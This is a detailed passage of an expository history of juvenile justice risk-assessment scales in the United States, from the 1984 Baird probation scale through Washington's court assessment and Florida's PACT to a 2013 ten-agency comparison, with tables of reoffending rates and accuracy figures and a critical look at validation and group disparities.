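The New Zealand committee had ruled out using its score even as the basis of a probation officer's report. About ten years later, American probation departments were starting to score youths routinely. Their scales came from adult probation, and the designers intended them mainly for allocating officers' time. This was a more modest use than identifying future delinquents at age six, which may be why many departments did not insist on a test first.

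### An adult system adapted for juveniles

By 1984 hundreds of agencies in the United States and Canada were classifying adult probationers and parolees with a system promoted by the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency. An officer gave each person two scores, one for the risk of a new offence and one for needs such as drug treatment or job training. The two scores set the level of supervision, and managers added up the results to estimate how much staff time each office needed.

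Baird, Storrs and Connelly adapted this system for young people in *Classification of Juveniles in Corrections* (1984), a report for OJJDP. Christopher Baird, the lead author, later led the 2013 comparison of ten agencies. The team did not expect the adult scale to work unchanged for juveniles, because young people's circumstances change quickly, they spend less time under supervision, and they have not yet built up the long records that researchers use to predict adult offending. The juvenile scale has eight items.

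| Item | No points | In between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first court finding | 16 or older | 14 or 15: 3 | 13 or younger: 5 |
| Prior offending | No arrests | Arrests only: 2; court finding, no assault: 3 | Court finding, with an assault: 5 |
| Placements of 30 days or more | None | One: 2 | Two or more: 4 |
| Drug abuse | None that affects functioning | Some disruption: 2 | Chronic: 5 |
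| Alcohol abuse | None that affects functioning | Occasional: 1 | Chronic: 3 |
| Parental control | Generally effective | Inconsistent: 2 | Little or none: 4 |
| School discipline | Attending or graduated | Minor problems: 1; severe: 3 | Not attending or expelled: 5 |
| Friends | Good influence | Delinquent companions: 2 | Gang member: 4 |

A hypothetical boy of 15 was first found delinquent at 14, for theft, and is now back in court. He gets 3 points for his age at that finding and 3 for the finding itself. He gets another 2 for cannabis use that causes some disruption, 2 for inconsistent parenting, 3 for serious truancy and 2 for delinquent friends, which brings his total to 15 out of a possible 35. An officer who judged his drug use and his parents more harshly could give him 20. Only 14 of the 35 points come from a youth's record. The other 21 come from ratings of drug use, drinking,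 home, school and friends, some of which depend heavily on the officer's judgment.

### From the total to the number of visits

Baird and colleagues left each probation department to choose its own cut-offs for this scale, and departments could consider both their recidivism data and their resources. The only example they printed was for a separate scale used inside institutions, where 20 points or more meant maximum custody. A probation department with few officers could raise its cut-off until the high-risk group matched the staff available. This is a reasonable way to ration visits, but it means that "high risk" could have different meanings in two counties using the same form.

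A grid then combined risk with need. In the example given, every high-risk youth received maximum supervision and every moderate-risk youth received medium supervision. Needs affected the level only for low-risk youth, who moved from minimum to medium supervision if they had many problems.

Each supervision level required a minimum number of contacts. In one set of sample standards, regular supervision required an officer to meet the youth four times a month, meet the parents twice and contact the school once. Intensive supervision raised these minimums to six, three and two. Baird and colleagues advised departments that could not meet their own standards to lower them temporarily and report the shortfall to their funders.

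Officers were to rescore each youth at regular intervals on a second form, which gave more weight to behaviour under supervision. Findings from one study site had given good reason to rescore, since officers' judgements at intake had little relation to later success or failure, but their judgements after 90 days or more with a youth had "considerable validity".

### The evidence behind the items

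The eight items came from three sources. Baird and colleagues first looked at scales already in use, some of which included items of doubtful validity from adult forms. Most were too new for anyone to know how accurate they were, and some agencies had never followed up their cases systematically. Earlier studies of juvenile parole in Illinois, California and Wisconsin suggested that a youth's record was the best available predictor.

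The third source was new data on 743 youths from agencies in five states, but the agencies' records differed too much to combine. Only 307 came from the two probation samples, 237 in Orange County, California, and 70 in Hennepin County, Minnesota. The other 436 were already in state institutions. For these youths, the researchers compared each characteristic with past offending, but a characteristic associated with a long record does not necessarily predict a new offence.

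Even the probation data gave mixed support. In Orange County, the strongest predictor of later offending was drug abuse, with a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Alcohol abuse and friends had no significant correlation with later offending, but both went into the scale because they had done better in other analyses. In Hennepin County, school problems and family relationships had no significant correlation with the number of new offences.

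Baird and colleagues gave no rule for turning correlations into points and reported no test of the finished scale. Their introduction describes the system's scales as "modified, revalidated and reformated" for juveniles, but the rest of the report does not fully support that description. They later call the risk form an example that an agency could use to build its own, and advise agencies to evaluate and revise it routinely.

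### Why departments wanted a score

In the early 1980s, critics called probation a slap on the wrist, while lawmakers wanted it to relieve overcrowded institutions. Baird and colleagues offered managers a way to defend probation with a classification system that let them count the hours mandatory work required. Legislators who would not fund staffing based on a fixed number of cases per officer had been more willing to fund those hours.

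The same figures let managers check on their staff. In a sample report, three officers in one unit have 25%, 34% and 61% of their cases at the maximum level, and a supervisor would want to know whether the third had harder cases or was misusing the form. Standard forms were also meant to provide "legal credibility". Federal courts had begun to intervene in corrections, and in 1977 one called classification essential to a safe and orderly prison. In *Classifying Juveniles*, Baird (1986) again recommended risk and needs scores as aids to planning, monitoring and accountability.

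In the 1990s, the pressure to adopt points scales came from crowding. According to the Virginia Department of Juvenile Justice's *Development of a Model Risk Assessment for Juvenile Felony Offenders* (1997), one state institution designed for 200 youths held 395 in May 1996, and officials worried about lawsuits. A study of 14 states had found that at least a third of the youths in training schools scored low or medium on scales that each state's officials had helped draw up. States commonly paid $35,000 to $60,000 a year for each training school place.

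Most of these benefits do not depend on whether the score predicts anything. If every officer applies a poor scale in the same way, decisions still become more consistent, and a budget based on it looks just as orderly. A manager could be satisfied with a scale for years without learning whether the youths it rated high-risk reoffended more than the others.

### How far formal scores had spread

Two surveys give a rough picture of how widely states used juvenile risk assessment in the late 1980s. Barton and Gorsuch (1988), whose results the Virginia report quotes, received responses from 37 state juvenile corrections agencies. Of these, 47% used formal risk tools, 30% classified youths formally without such tools, and 22% had no formal method. Towberman (1992), in *National Survey of Juvenile Risk Assessment*, surveyed all 50 states in the autumn of 1989 and sent out a summary in June 1990.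 Towberman found that most states had "some semblance" of risk assessment, but only a minority had a formal instrument.

Among the states that assessed risk, formally or informally, 77% used the current offence as a deciding criterion and 79% considered past offences. Yet according to the Virginia report, most studies find that the seriousness of the current offence does not predict reoffending, and in many of them youths with more serious offences reoffend less. States were evidently mixing two questions: how likely a youth was to reoffend and how severely to respond to his current offence. Towberman called for research on how the risk factors related to recidivism.

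Much of the later growth involved the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), a private non-profit research and consulting firm where Baird had become vice-president. Between 1990 and 1995, NCCD worked with about 30 states and counties to develop, introduce or revise risk and classification systems. By 2014, 33 states had a uniform statewide assessment in juvenile probation, according to Juvenile Justice GPS's *Statewide Risk Assessment in Juvenile Probation*.

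### Federal guidance and state law

In the 1990s OJJDP also promoted scores through its Comprehensive Strategy for Serious, Violent, and Chronic Juvenile Offenders. The strategy called for graduated sanctions, ranging from light supervision to secure confinement, and recommended choosing each youth's sanction from a grid of offence severity against risk. NCCD had helped to design this approach, and the strategy's policies on assessment came from a monograph by NCCD's Richard Wiebush. So NCCD helped to write the federal advice and also built scales under contract and, in several places, tested them.

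Michigan already used a grid of this kind. A youth with one of the most serious offences and an earlier finding of the same kind went to a high-security facility regardless of his score. For a moderately serious offence with no earlier serious finding, placement depended on the score. Low- and medium-risk youths stayed in the community, while high-risk youths went to a low-security facility. The score was first meant for planning officers' monthly workloads, but it could now help decide whether a youth lived at home.

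Wisconsin law requires a risk instrument, and in 1996 Virginia's General Assembly ordered the state's juvenile justice department to develop one.

Detention screening, the decision whether to hold an arrested youth until the hearing, developed separately. Steinhart (2006), in *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment*, a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation's campaign to reduce detention, describes how local judges, prosecutors, defenders and probation staff agreed on the points. They borrowed some items from earlier research and chose the rest by "informed guesswork"; among the campaign's sites, only New York City derived its scale statistically. In Santa Clara County, California, a youth with ten points qualified for detention, and a charge of selling drugs alone scored ten. Researchers tested two early scales, in San Francisco and in Broward County, Florida, in 1989 and 1990. More than 94%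 of the released youths stayed out of trouble until their hearing, and more than 94% appeared in court. These are good results, although Broward counted a new arrest as a failure only if the youth also went back to detention. The tests followed only released youths, so they cannot show how many detained youths would have done as well. Florida wrote the Broward model into state law, and the campaign's scales spread to more than 15 states. But Steinhart reports that the sites rarely validated their scales formally, because officials were usually content with the results they saw.

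### Borrowed scales and local data

In their 1984 report, Baird and colleagues recommended that a department borrow a proven scale, record its results and adjust it later, because building one from scratch took too much time and money. They argued that good scales looked much alike wherever they came from, and cited a study in which several different scales had predicted about equally well on one group of offenders. But that study did not test whether one scale would work on several populations, which is what a department needs to know before borrowing one.

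The evidence on the second question was less reassuring. The Virginia report compares the items on eight juvenile scales, including Baird's. School problems appear on all eight, and age at first referral and substance abuse on seven, which supports the case for borrowing. The current offence appears on only four, and its relationship to reoffending differs among them. In two counties, youths with felonies reoffended more than youths with misdemeanours. In Lucas County, Ohio, misdemeanours were the stronger predictor, and in Michigan non-assaultive offences were. A department that borrowed a scale with the opposite pattern to its own would give more points to the youths who were less likely to reoffend.

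Scales drawn up locally could also fail if officials chose the items without data. Rhode Island had chosen its items by consensus, and NCCD checked the result by following 389 youths for 18 months. In the high-risk group, 49% were arrested or referred for a new felony, compared with 21% in both the medium- and low-risk groups. The state had therefore been supervising two groups differently even though their rates were the same. NCCD then built a new scale from the same youths' records, and on it the rates ranged from 9% at the lowest level to 63% at the highest. The new scale would probably have separated the risk levels less sharply in new cases.

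The model scale itself performed poorly in Arizona. Ashford and Croy (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism*, tested Wisconsin's "Juvenile Probation and Aftercare Risk" form, which its supporters were promoting as a model for other states. The title and number of items match the form in the 1984 report. Only one of the eight items was significantly related to recidivism, and the total score did not distinguish youths who reoffended from those who did not.

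Ten years later, Lecroy, Krysik and Palumbo (1998), in *Empirical Validation of the Arizona Risk/Needs Instrument and Assessment Process*, examined the assessment that Arizona was then using, with records of youths active in the system between October 1995 and October 1997. It predicted less accurately than the probation officers did. This goes against the usual result when researchers compare formulas with human judgement. (Later instruments from Arizona and Virginia both went through the 2013 comparison.)

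### Virginia's interim scale

Virginia's legislature wanted an instrument to help judges choose dispositions for youths found delinquent of felonies. The state had already piloted two instruments in six counties in the early 1990s, both by Donna Towberman, who had surveyed the states. A steering committee rejected them as cumbersome. It also objected that the risk score did not lead to any decision, and that the scale was based on youths committed to state custody, although the courts would use it on everyone found delinquent.

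The new study group of judges and officials rejected a scale based on consensus. It also did not want simply to adopt another state's scale because, in the experience of its consultant, NCCD, each place has some predictors of its own. But the group had only about four months, which was too short for research on Virginia's own youths. NCCD proposed a compromise. It took the scales it had recently built for Nebraska, Rhode Island and Travis County, Texas, and kept the items they shared.

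The resulting scale had six items: number of referrals to court, age at first referral, assaults, friends, substance abuse and school problems. Totals ran from −4 to 12, and 8 or more meant "very high" risk. The best cut-offs differed from site to site, so NCCD looked for one set that worked reasonably well in all three. It then scored the 1,365 youths from those sites and compared their risk levels with their later arrests.

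| Site | Any new arrest: low risk | Any new arrest: very high risk | Felony arrest: low risk | Felony arrest: very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 23% | 74% | 2% | 32% |
| Rhode Island | 23% | 86% | 13% | 76% |
| Travis County | 41% | 82% | 22% | 44% |

NCCD concluded that the scale worked reasonably well in a variety of places and so would probably work in Virginia. In every site, the very high group was rearrested at least twice as often as the low group, but the rates for the same risk level differed between sites. A "very high" score went with a 32% chance of a felony arrest within 18 months in Nebraska and a 76% chance in Rhode Island. In Travis County, low-risk youths were rearrested almost twice as often as low-risk youths elsewhere. NCCD suggested that the county's shorter follow-up of 12 months might help to explain its weaker results, but a shorter follow-up should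 have produced fewer arrests. A Virginia judge who read "low risk" on a form would have had no way to know which of these places Virginia resembled.

NCCD had also chosen the items, points and cut-offs by trying out versions on these same 1,365 youths, so the test did not validate the scale even for the three original sites.

NCCD wrote that how well the scale worked in Virginia "isn't known for certain", and recommended validating it on at least 1,000 of the state's own youths. Researchers could score old cases whose outcomes were already on file, which would be quick but expensive, and some records would be incomplete. Or they could score new cases and wait for the outcomes, which would give better data but take about two years.

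In the meantime, NCCD recommended that the group consider using the scale anyway. Probation staff could use it to set levels of supervision, and judges could consult it voluntarily, though never as the only ground for a disposition. NCCD thought its warnings mattered less for supervision because a youth on probation had already kept his liberty. This reasoning has some merit, since an unnecessary visit harms a youth much less than a mistaken commitment. But the state could have first scored youths without showing anyone the results, which would have produced the same validation data without giving judges an untested score.

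### Alameda County redraws the lines

Alameda County, California, adopted the Comprehensive Strategy as official policy in August 1996. With NCCD's help, a committee of probation supervisors adapted a scale that other agencies had used and validated on California probationers. It had the same eight items as the 1984 form but gave more points for serious prior offences and for delinquent friends. The county took its cut-offs from other California counties, where the reoffending rate had roughly doubled from the low-risk group to the medium-risk group, and again from medium to high.

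Unlike most jurisdictions that borrowed the scale, Alameda County then arranged a test of it with a federal grant. For the National Council on Crime and Delinquency's *Alameda County Placement Risk Assessment Validation* (2001), probation officers scored the files of 954 youths whose cases had ended in 1996, about half with supervision at home and half with a placement. The main outcome was a new court finding within a year, and 31.8% of the youths had one. The council then revised the scale and scored the same youths again.

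| Risk level | Borrowed scale: youths | Borrowed scale: new finding | Revised scale: youths | Revised scale: new finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 587 | 23.1% | 107 | 9.3% |
| Moderate | 225 | 40.4% | 609 | 27.1% |
| High | 142 | 53.5% | 238 | 53.8% |

The borrowed scale predicted reoffending, but the cut-offs borrowed with it fitted badly. They put 62% of the youths in a low-risk group that reoffended not much less than average. The scale also treated girls and boys unequally. Among high-risk girls, 41% had new findings, compared with 44% of moderate-risk boys, so a county that followed the levels would have been stricter with the girls even though they posed slightly less risk.

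Some of the points were wrong for Alameda as well. Chronic drinkers got three points and occasional drinkers one, but 27% of the chronic drinkers had a new finding, compared with 42% of the occasional ones. Gang members got twice as many points as other youths with delinquent friends but reoffended at about the same rate. Still, once NCCD had merged some of the categories, seven of the eight items were significantly related to new findings, compared with only one of eight in Arizona. The two places had tried much the same form, and neither could have known beforehand how well it would work there.

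NCCD lowered the cut-offs and changed some of the points. The gap in reoffending rates between the low- and high-risk groups grew from 30 percentage points to 44, and high-risk girls now reoffended more often than moderate-risk boys. The AUC, calculated from the counts at each risk level, rose only from 0.63 to 0.66. Most of the improvement therefore came from better cut-offs, which a county can set only if it knows which of its own youths reoffended.

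NCCD called the revised scale valid and equitable for the county's youths. But it had fitted the revision to the same 954 youths, so it had properly tested only the old scale. Some groups were also too small to settle whether the scale was equitable by race. The 13 high-risk Asian youths had a lower rate of new findings (31%) than moderate-risk Black youths (32%), and NCCD advised the county to keep monitoring the issue.

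NCCD also argued that false positives were irrelevant because a high score placed a youth in a group with a higher rate of failure and did not predict that he would fail, much as a doctor may class a cancer as likely to return without saying that it will. Baird and colleagues had made a similar argument in 1984, when the score determined how often an officer called, and the argument is sound for that purpose. But in April 2000 NCCD presented the revised scale to the county's judges and probation supervisors, and officers were to submit the score with their recommendations on whether to place a youth outside the home. Of the 238 youths rated high-risk on the revised scale, 110 had no new finding within the year. A judge who sends one of them to a group home because of the score has acted on a prediction about that youth.

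## Washington State's court assessment and its adoption in Florida

While Alameda County was adapting and testing the 1984 scale, Washington State was building a much longer instrument around it. The state did so because of the 1997 Community Juvenile Accountability Act, which paid for juvenile courts to run programmes that research had shown to reduce reoffending. In return, the courts had to use one statewide assessment to decide which youths entered which programme. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Assessing Risk for Re-Offense* (2004) describes this history. The courts wanted a risk level so that they could concentrate on the youths most likely to reoffend, and a profile of each youth's problems, since family therapy does little for a youth whose problems don't stem from the family.

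### A short form and a long one

The courts' administrators developed the assessment with the institute, a research body that the legislature had created. Its staff reviewed the research on delinquency and several existing tools. Outside experts commented on a draft in the summer of 1997, more than 40 court professionals helped refine it, and in 1998 a dozen courts tried it on 150 youths. The administrators left out neighbourhood, although it correlates with delinquency, because they thought it unfair to raise a youth's score for where he lived.

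Probation staff filled in a short pre-screen for every youth on probation, and the pre-screen alone set the risk level. The full assessment had 132 items and needed an interview with the youth and the family, so the courts required it only for youths at moderate or high risk. It covered ten areas, such as school, family and attitudes, and counted strengths as well as problems. For example, a youth who believed in the value of education got a protective point, and one who did not got a risk point.

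Courts based decisions directly on the assessment results. To enter Functional Family Therapy, for example, a youth had to be at moderate or high risk and score at least 6 out of 24 for family problems. Many courts moved low-risk youths to large caseloads, which a single officer supervised mainly by telephone.

### How two scores make a risk level

The pre-screen produces two scores. The criminal history score runs from 0 to 31 and covers items such as age at first offence, past offences and time in detention. The social history score runs from 0 to 18 and covers school, friends, parents, drugs, abuse and mental health, with one point for being male.

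The hypothetical 15-year-old who scored 15 on the 1984 form would score 5 for criminal history if both his offences were misdemeanours and a court had once ordered him into detention. He would get 3 points for starting at 14, 1 for the two misdemeanours and 1 for the detention order. His social history score would be 8, made up of 1 point for being a boy, 2 for disruptive drug use, 1 for obeying his parents only sometimes, 2 for having friends who are all a bad influence and 2 for truancy serious enough for a court petition.

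Staff look up the two scores in a grid. The percentages below are the rates of any new offence within six months among the youths whose records the institute used to build the grid.

| Criminal history | Social history 0–5 | Social history 6–9 | Social history 10–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low (5%) | Low (8%) | Moderate (18%) |
| 3–4 | Low (6%) | Moderate (15%) | High (28%) |
| 5–7 | Low (7%) | Moderate (22%) | High (31%) |
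| 8–31 | Moderate (16%) | High (33%) | High (35%) |

The boy is at moderate risk. If he had also run away from home twice, he would get two more points and move to high risk. The institute used a grid instead of adding the scores together because youths with few social problems seldom reoffended, even when their records were moderately long.

### What Washington tested before 1999

The grid comes from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Validation of the Washington State Juvenile Court Assessment* (November 1998), an interim study published just before the courts began to use the tool. The criminal history half was well tested. The institute scored the 1995 records of 15,548 youths on diversion, 8,827 on probation and 1,367 released from state institutions. Reoffending over 18 months rose with the score, and youths with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate in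 all three groups.

The social history half had much less evidence behind it. The institute used data from an earlier state programme whose questionnaire had similar items. The data covered 1,404 youths, all in court for the first time, with six months of follow-up. The institute sorted them into the 12 cells of the grid and then assigned each cell a level based on the results. Cells with rates of 10% or less became "low", and cells above 25% became "high". One cell contained only 19 youths. The institute called these levels empirically validated, but the evidence came from the same youths it had used to set them.

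### The 2004 validation

The courts adopted the assessment across the state during 1999. Robert Barnoski, the institute's researcher, took the youths pre-screened that year and followed them for 18 months, then allowed another 12 months for the courts to decide any new cases. He published his findings in March 2004. By then the courts had been assessing about 10,000 youths a year, and by June 2003 they had used the assessments to assign about 8,300 youths to programmes.

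The sample was 20,339 pre-screens of 16,593 youths.

| Risk level | Pre-screens | Any new offence | New felony | New violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,880 | 34.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | 5,817 | 47.8% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| High | 8,642 | 61.8% | 32.2% | 11.0% |

High-risk youths committed new felonies at nearly three times the rate of low-risk youths, and the AUC was 0.64, about average for a juvenile instrument. Predictive accuracy showed little shrinkage between samples. For any new offence, the AUC calculated from the counts at each risk level was 0.66 in the 1998 sample and 0.63 in the 1999 cases, although the follow-ups differed in length. Still, about two thirds of the high-risk pre-screens were not followed by a felony.

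Some cells of the grid were in the wrong order. Youths with a criminal history score of 3 or 4 and a social history score of 10 or more counted as high-risk, and 20.0% of them committed a new felony. Two of the cells labelled "moderate" had higher rates, 21.4% and 22.4%.

The scale also overstated girls' risk relative to boys', a fault NCCD had found in Alameda County. Among high-risk girls, 18% committed a new felony, compared with 23% of moderate-risk boys. Barnoski suggested correcting this by giving boys ten points for their sex instead of one. With the existing grid, that would have put every boy at moderate risk or above, so the cut-offs would have had to change as well. Reoffending rose with each risk level among African American, Asian American, Native American and white youths, but the rates at a given level differed between the groups.

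Barnoski also checked whether the pre-screen items were assigned the right points. When he used a statistical model to weight the items instead, the AUC for felonies rose to about 0.70. The model was tested on the same cases it was fitted to, but with 20,000 cases this probably accounts for only a little of the gain. Three items (confinement in a state institution, escapes and neglect) added nothing to the prediction once the model included the others.

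### Did the data have to come from use?

The institute had explained in 1998 why it could not finish testing first. A full validation required assessing a representative group of youths and then waiting two and a half years, so it could not be finished before 2003. The courts needed to know by January 1999 whether they could use the pre-screen to decide who was eligible for the programmes.

The state's court database held offence records but no answers about a youth's friends, parents and school, so someone had to start asking those questions. The institute did more preparatory work than most of the agencies that borrowed the 1984 scale. The courts began with fairly mild uses of the scores. They could send a youth with a high score to family therapy and have an officer visit a youth with a low score less often.

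But the argument shows only that staff had to fill in the form. The courts could have set the first year's scores aside and chosen youths for treatment in some other way, as Virginia could have done with its interim scale. This would have delayed a programme that the legislature wanted quickly, but it would have prevented therapy given because of a score from distorting the results, as the clinic referrals did slightly in the Bronx. As a compromise, the institute could have told the courts that the criminal history score had passed its test and that the grid was provisional.

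### Florida adapts the assessment

Washington's assessment soon led to commercial versions, including the Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument, which Virginia later used, and the Positive Achievement Change Tool, or PACT. Early and Blankenship (2012), in *Validity and Reliability of the Florida PACT Risk and Needs Assessment Instrument*, describe how Florida's Department of Juvenile Justice developed PACT in 2005 with the company Assessments.com, using federal money. State law required the department to classify each child's risk. PACT kept Washington's two stages, with a 46-item pre-screen and a 126-item full assessment. Florida changed the terminology and added questions on mental health, depression and suicide. Software filled in the criminal history from state records.

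The two scores still ran from 0 to 31 and from 0 to 18, but the grid was different and had four levels.

| Criminal history | Social history 0–5 | Social history 6–9 | Social history 10–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | Low | Moderate |
| 6–8 | Low | Moderate | Moderate-high |
| 9–11 | Moderate | Moderate-high | High |
| 12–31 | Moderate-high | High | High |

If the Florida form gave the hypothetical boy the same 5 and 8 points, he would be low-risk there. If he had run away twice, he would be high-risk in Washington and moderate-risk in Florida.

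Florida had data on its own youths for only half of this grid. It piloted PACT in Hillsborough and Pinellas counties and in 2006 hired the Justice Research Center, a Tallahassee firm, for a "pre-validation". No social history data were available yet, so the researchers calculated criminal history scores from the records of an older screening form. They split the youths into two groups at 8 points, and 17% of the lower group had a new court finding or conviction, compared with more than half of the upper group. The AUC ranged from 0.65 for misdemeanours to 0.85 for violent offences. Early and Blankenship call this review limited in scope and say it pointed to the need for another once the tool was fully in use. The department was already introducing PACT statewide and finished in 2006. The columns of Florida's grid have the same social history cut-offs as Washington's.

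Florida could not make quite the same defense as Washington, which had started with new questions, because it was adopting an instrument that Washington had already validated and whose faults were known. Barnoski had published the problem with girls' scores a year before Florida began. Florida's social history score still had a maximum of 18, which leaves no room for the ten points he had suggested for boys.

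### What Florida found afterwards

Michael Baglivio, who worked for the department, ran the first test of the whole score. He examined 8,132 assessments from November 2005 to February 2007 and checked for new juvenile referrals within 12 months. In *The assessment of risk to recidivate among a juvenile offending population*, Baglivio (2009) judged the tool valid for both sexes and found that its risk levels were significantly related to reoffending. But the AUC was a disappointing 0.59 for boys, for girls and for both together, lower than any of the 2006 figures for criminal history alone.

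Early and Blankenship then studied 80,192 releases between mid-2007 and mid-2009 from the department's programmes, which ranged from diversion to secure institutions. They counted new arrests in the 12 months after release.

| PACT level | Share of releases | All | Girls | Boys | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 35% | 25% | 39% | 31% | 41% |
| Moderate | 15% | 50% | 40% | 53% | 46% | 55% |
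| Moderate-high | 19% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 53% | 65% |
| High | 15% | 64% | 50% | 68% | 58% | 70% |

The AUC in Florida was 0.63, about the same as in Washington. The two highest risk levels are hard to distinguish. Among youths released from day treatment, the score barely predicted rearrest, with 51% of the low-risk group and 58% of the high-risk group arrested again.

Early and Blankenship concluded that PACT was neutral as to gender and race because arrests rose with risk level in every group and the AUCs were similar. Both findings are true, but they concern how well the score ranks youths within a group. High-risk girls were arrested slightly less often than moderate-risk boys, and low-risk non-white youths considerably more often than low-risk white youths. Some of the racial gap may come from police practice rather than behaviour. Whatever the cause, an official who treated everyone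 at one risk level the same way would be doing so despite differences in arrest rates between groups.

The evaluation also found problems with the scoring. When the researchers calculated social history scores by hand, some did not match the software's. A newer manual from the developers explained some of the differences, but not all. In a separate exercise, staff watched videotaped interviews with two youths and filled in the form. More than 90% agreed on whether the boy had a history of abuse or neglect, but only 62% chose the most common answer on parental authority, 63% on friends and 52% on school performance. These items account for much of the social history score, and one different answer can move a youth to another level.

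### The score enters the disposition

In 2013 the department began using PACT levels to help decide where a youth would live. It introduced a disposition matrix, a grid of PACT levels against the seriousness of the current offence, to guide the recommendations that probation officers make to judges. Each cell contains a range of options, and officers must start with the least restrictive. For a non-violent felony, the options range from diversion to probation with extra services for a moderate-risk youth, and from probation to a non-secure residential facility for a moderate-high-risk youth.

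In the 2012 figures, 45% of girls rated moderate-high risk were arrested again, compared with 53% of boys rated moderate risk. But under the matrix, an officer could recommend a residential facility for a moderate-high-risk girl and not for a moderate-risk boy, even if they had committed the same felony.

To test the matrix, the department's researchers worked out what it would have suggested for 38,117 youths released in the 2010–11 fiscal year, before the matrix existed. Youths whose placements fell within the suggested range had an average reoffending rate of 19.4%, compared with 38.7% for the others. The rate was about 34% for youths placed more restrictively than the matrix suggested and 54% for those placed less restrictively. The pattern held for both sexes, across racial groups and at each risk level.

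These differences are large, but they do not establish that following the matrix prevents crime. Judges chose the placements, and a youth placed more strictly than his score warranted may have been more troubled than the score showed. This explanation fits the lenient placements less well, because a judge who is lenient with a high-risk youth has presumably seen something in his favour, but there were only 691 lenient placements. Florida's courts were already placing 92% of the youths within the matrix's suggested ranges.

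Two years later the department was planning to replace the points with a decision tree, a model that sorts youths by a series of branching questions. Route Fifty's *Florida takes aim at juvenile recidivism with predictive analytics* (2015) quoted the department's head of research, Mark Greenwald, on the plan, which kept the PACT questions. Social Justice Solutions' *Florida’s New Predictive Risk Tool Likely to Drive Down Juvenile Incarceration* reports a comparison of the two methods by the department and a company called Algorhythm. The tree put 8% of youths in the top two levels, compared with 17% under the points, and was 66% accurate for its high-risk group, compared with 41%. Jesse Russell of NCCD, which sold a competing tool, remarked that "any tool can be made to produce any distribution you want". A smaller top group usually has a higher reoffending rate whichever method selects it,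 so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the cut-offs.

### Washington rebuilds the tool

Barnoski reported in 2004 that better weights would make the pre-screen more accurate, but the published rebuild came 15 years later. *Optimizing Youth Risk Assessment Performance* (2019) describes the development of a "Modified PACT" for Washington and notes that the original items and weights were based on theory. This delay weakens the argument for learning through use. The courts had the data and the institute had analysed them promptly, but nobody has an urgent reason to replace a tool that works moderately well.

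The likely gain was useful but modest. Barnoski's reweighting had raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.70. *Recrafting Youth Risk Assessment* (Hamilton, Kowalski and colleagues, 2019) reselected and reweighted the PACT items in Iowa, with separate models for boys and girls, and increased accuracy by an average of 7%. A 7% gain would raise an AUC of 0.64 to about 0.68. The study also found signs of reduced racial disparity. In one of PACT's weaker results, *Assessing the Predictive Utility of the Positive Achievement Change Tool* found that the score explained no more than 2% of the variation in reoffending at a juvenile agency in Texas.

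Both states no longer use the original PACT. Florida's probation officers must now use a two-part instrument, the Community Assessment Tool, to assess every youth charged with an offence. The Florida Administrative Code's *Intake Screening* rule, which dates from May 2020 and was still in force in September 2024, also directs them to use the disposition matrix as a guide when they write to the court.

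Washington's courts use the Juvenile Court Assessment Tool, which descends from PACT. Since 2022, the state's juvenile institutions have used a version of it called the Integrated Developmental Evaluation and Assessment (IDEA). The IDEA has 121 items, and staff repeat 82 of them later to see whether a youth's needs have changed. *Analysis of Domain Change in the Integrated Developmental Evaluation and Assessment (IDEA)* (Edelstein, 2026) followed 727 youths through these reassessments. In every model, the measured change depended significantly on which staff member filled in the form. For Black youths, staff tended to record growing problems with behaviour and aggression but declining mental health needs, which Edelstein thought might reflect bias. He recommended regular checks on whether different assessors rate the same youth alike.

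## The 2013 comparison of instruments in ten jurisdictions

In 2013, the year Florida tied its scores to dispositions, NCCD reported on a study that tested Florida's tool and eight others in the same way. OJJDP had paid for the study because practitioners and researchers doubted that several widely used instruments worked as well as people supposed. Baird and colleagues, who ran it for NCCD, note that private companies by then sold many of the tools and that few agencies had tested the ones they used. Published evaluations usually covered a single tool, each with its own methods, and some used very low standards for validity. One review of 47 studies of an adult inventory treated a correlation of 0.137 between score and reoffending as evidence that the inventory was valid.

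NCCD proposed the study and had helped create two of the nine tools. An advisory board of researchers and developers, some of whom sold other tools in the comparison, approved the methods. Its members could publish objections in the report, and five did.

### Nine tools and two tests

Three of the tools each served a single agency. Oregon had a 30-item form, Arizona's juvenile courts used a set of three formulas, and Arizona's juvenile institutions used an 18-item scale. The other six were for general use. Florida's PACT and Virginia's Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument were both based on Washington's court assessment. Georgia used a form with more than 150 items, derived from the youth version of COMPAS, a commercial system best known for its use in adult courts. Arkansas and two agencies in Nebraska used the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), a 42-item adaptation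 of an adult inventory. Solano County, California, used two free one-page scales, one for boys and one for girls. NCCD had chosen the ten items on the boys' scale because they predicted reoffending in most of 14 jurisdictions.

Baird and colleagues first tested inter-rater reliability. About 400 staff watched the same ten videotaped interviews with young people in the juvenile justice system, read each one's offence history, and filled in their own agency's form. One or more local experts scored the same cases to provide an answer key. The researchers set 75% agreement as the minimum, a threshold they admit is artificial. They mostly picked staff at random in the larger agencies, but Virginia's staff were volunteers, who may have been keener than average.

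For the second test, the researchers took youths whom staff had assessed as part of routine work, mostly between 2007 and 2009, and counted new court findings over the next 12 months. Arkansas and Arizona's institutions could supply data only on returns to custody, and the follow-up in Arkansas lasted nine months. Because the scores came from these assessments, the results show how the tools performed in daily use, including the effect of any mistakes staff made on the forms.

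Where a tool had four risk levels, this table combines the top two.

| Agency (tool) | Youths followed | Staff agreed with expert on risk level | Reoffended: low, moderate, high | Share rated high | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon (own form) | 12,370 | 62% | 5%, 14%, 23% | 16% | 0.70 |
| Virginia (screening instrument) | 1,919 | 79% | 11%, 27%, 42% | 22% | 0.68 |
| Solano County, boys (short scale) | 880 | 92% | 19%, 48%, 64% | 43% | 0.68 |
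| Solano County, girls (short scale) | 261 | 83% | 24%, 29%, 58% | 25% | 0.68 |
| Georgia (COMPAS derivative) | 7,412 | 92% | 26%, 47%, 47% | 4% | 0.64 |
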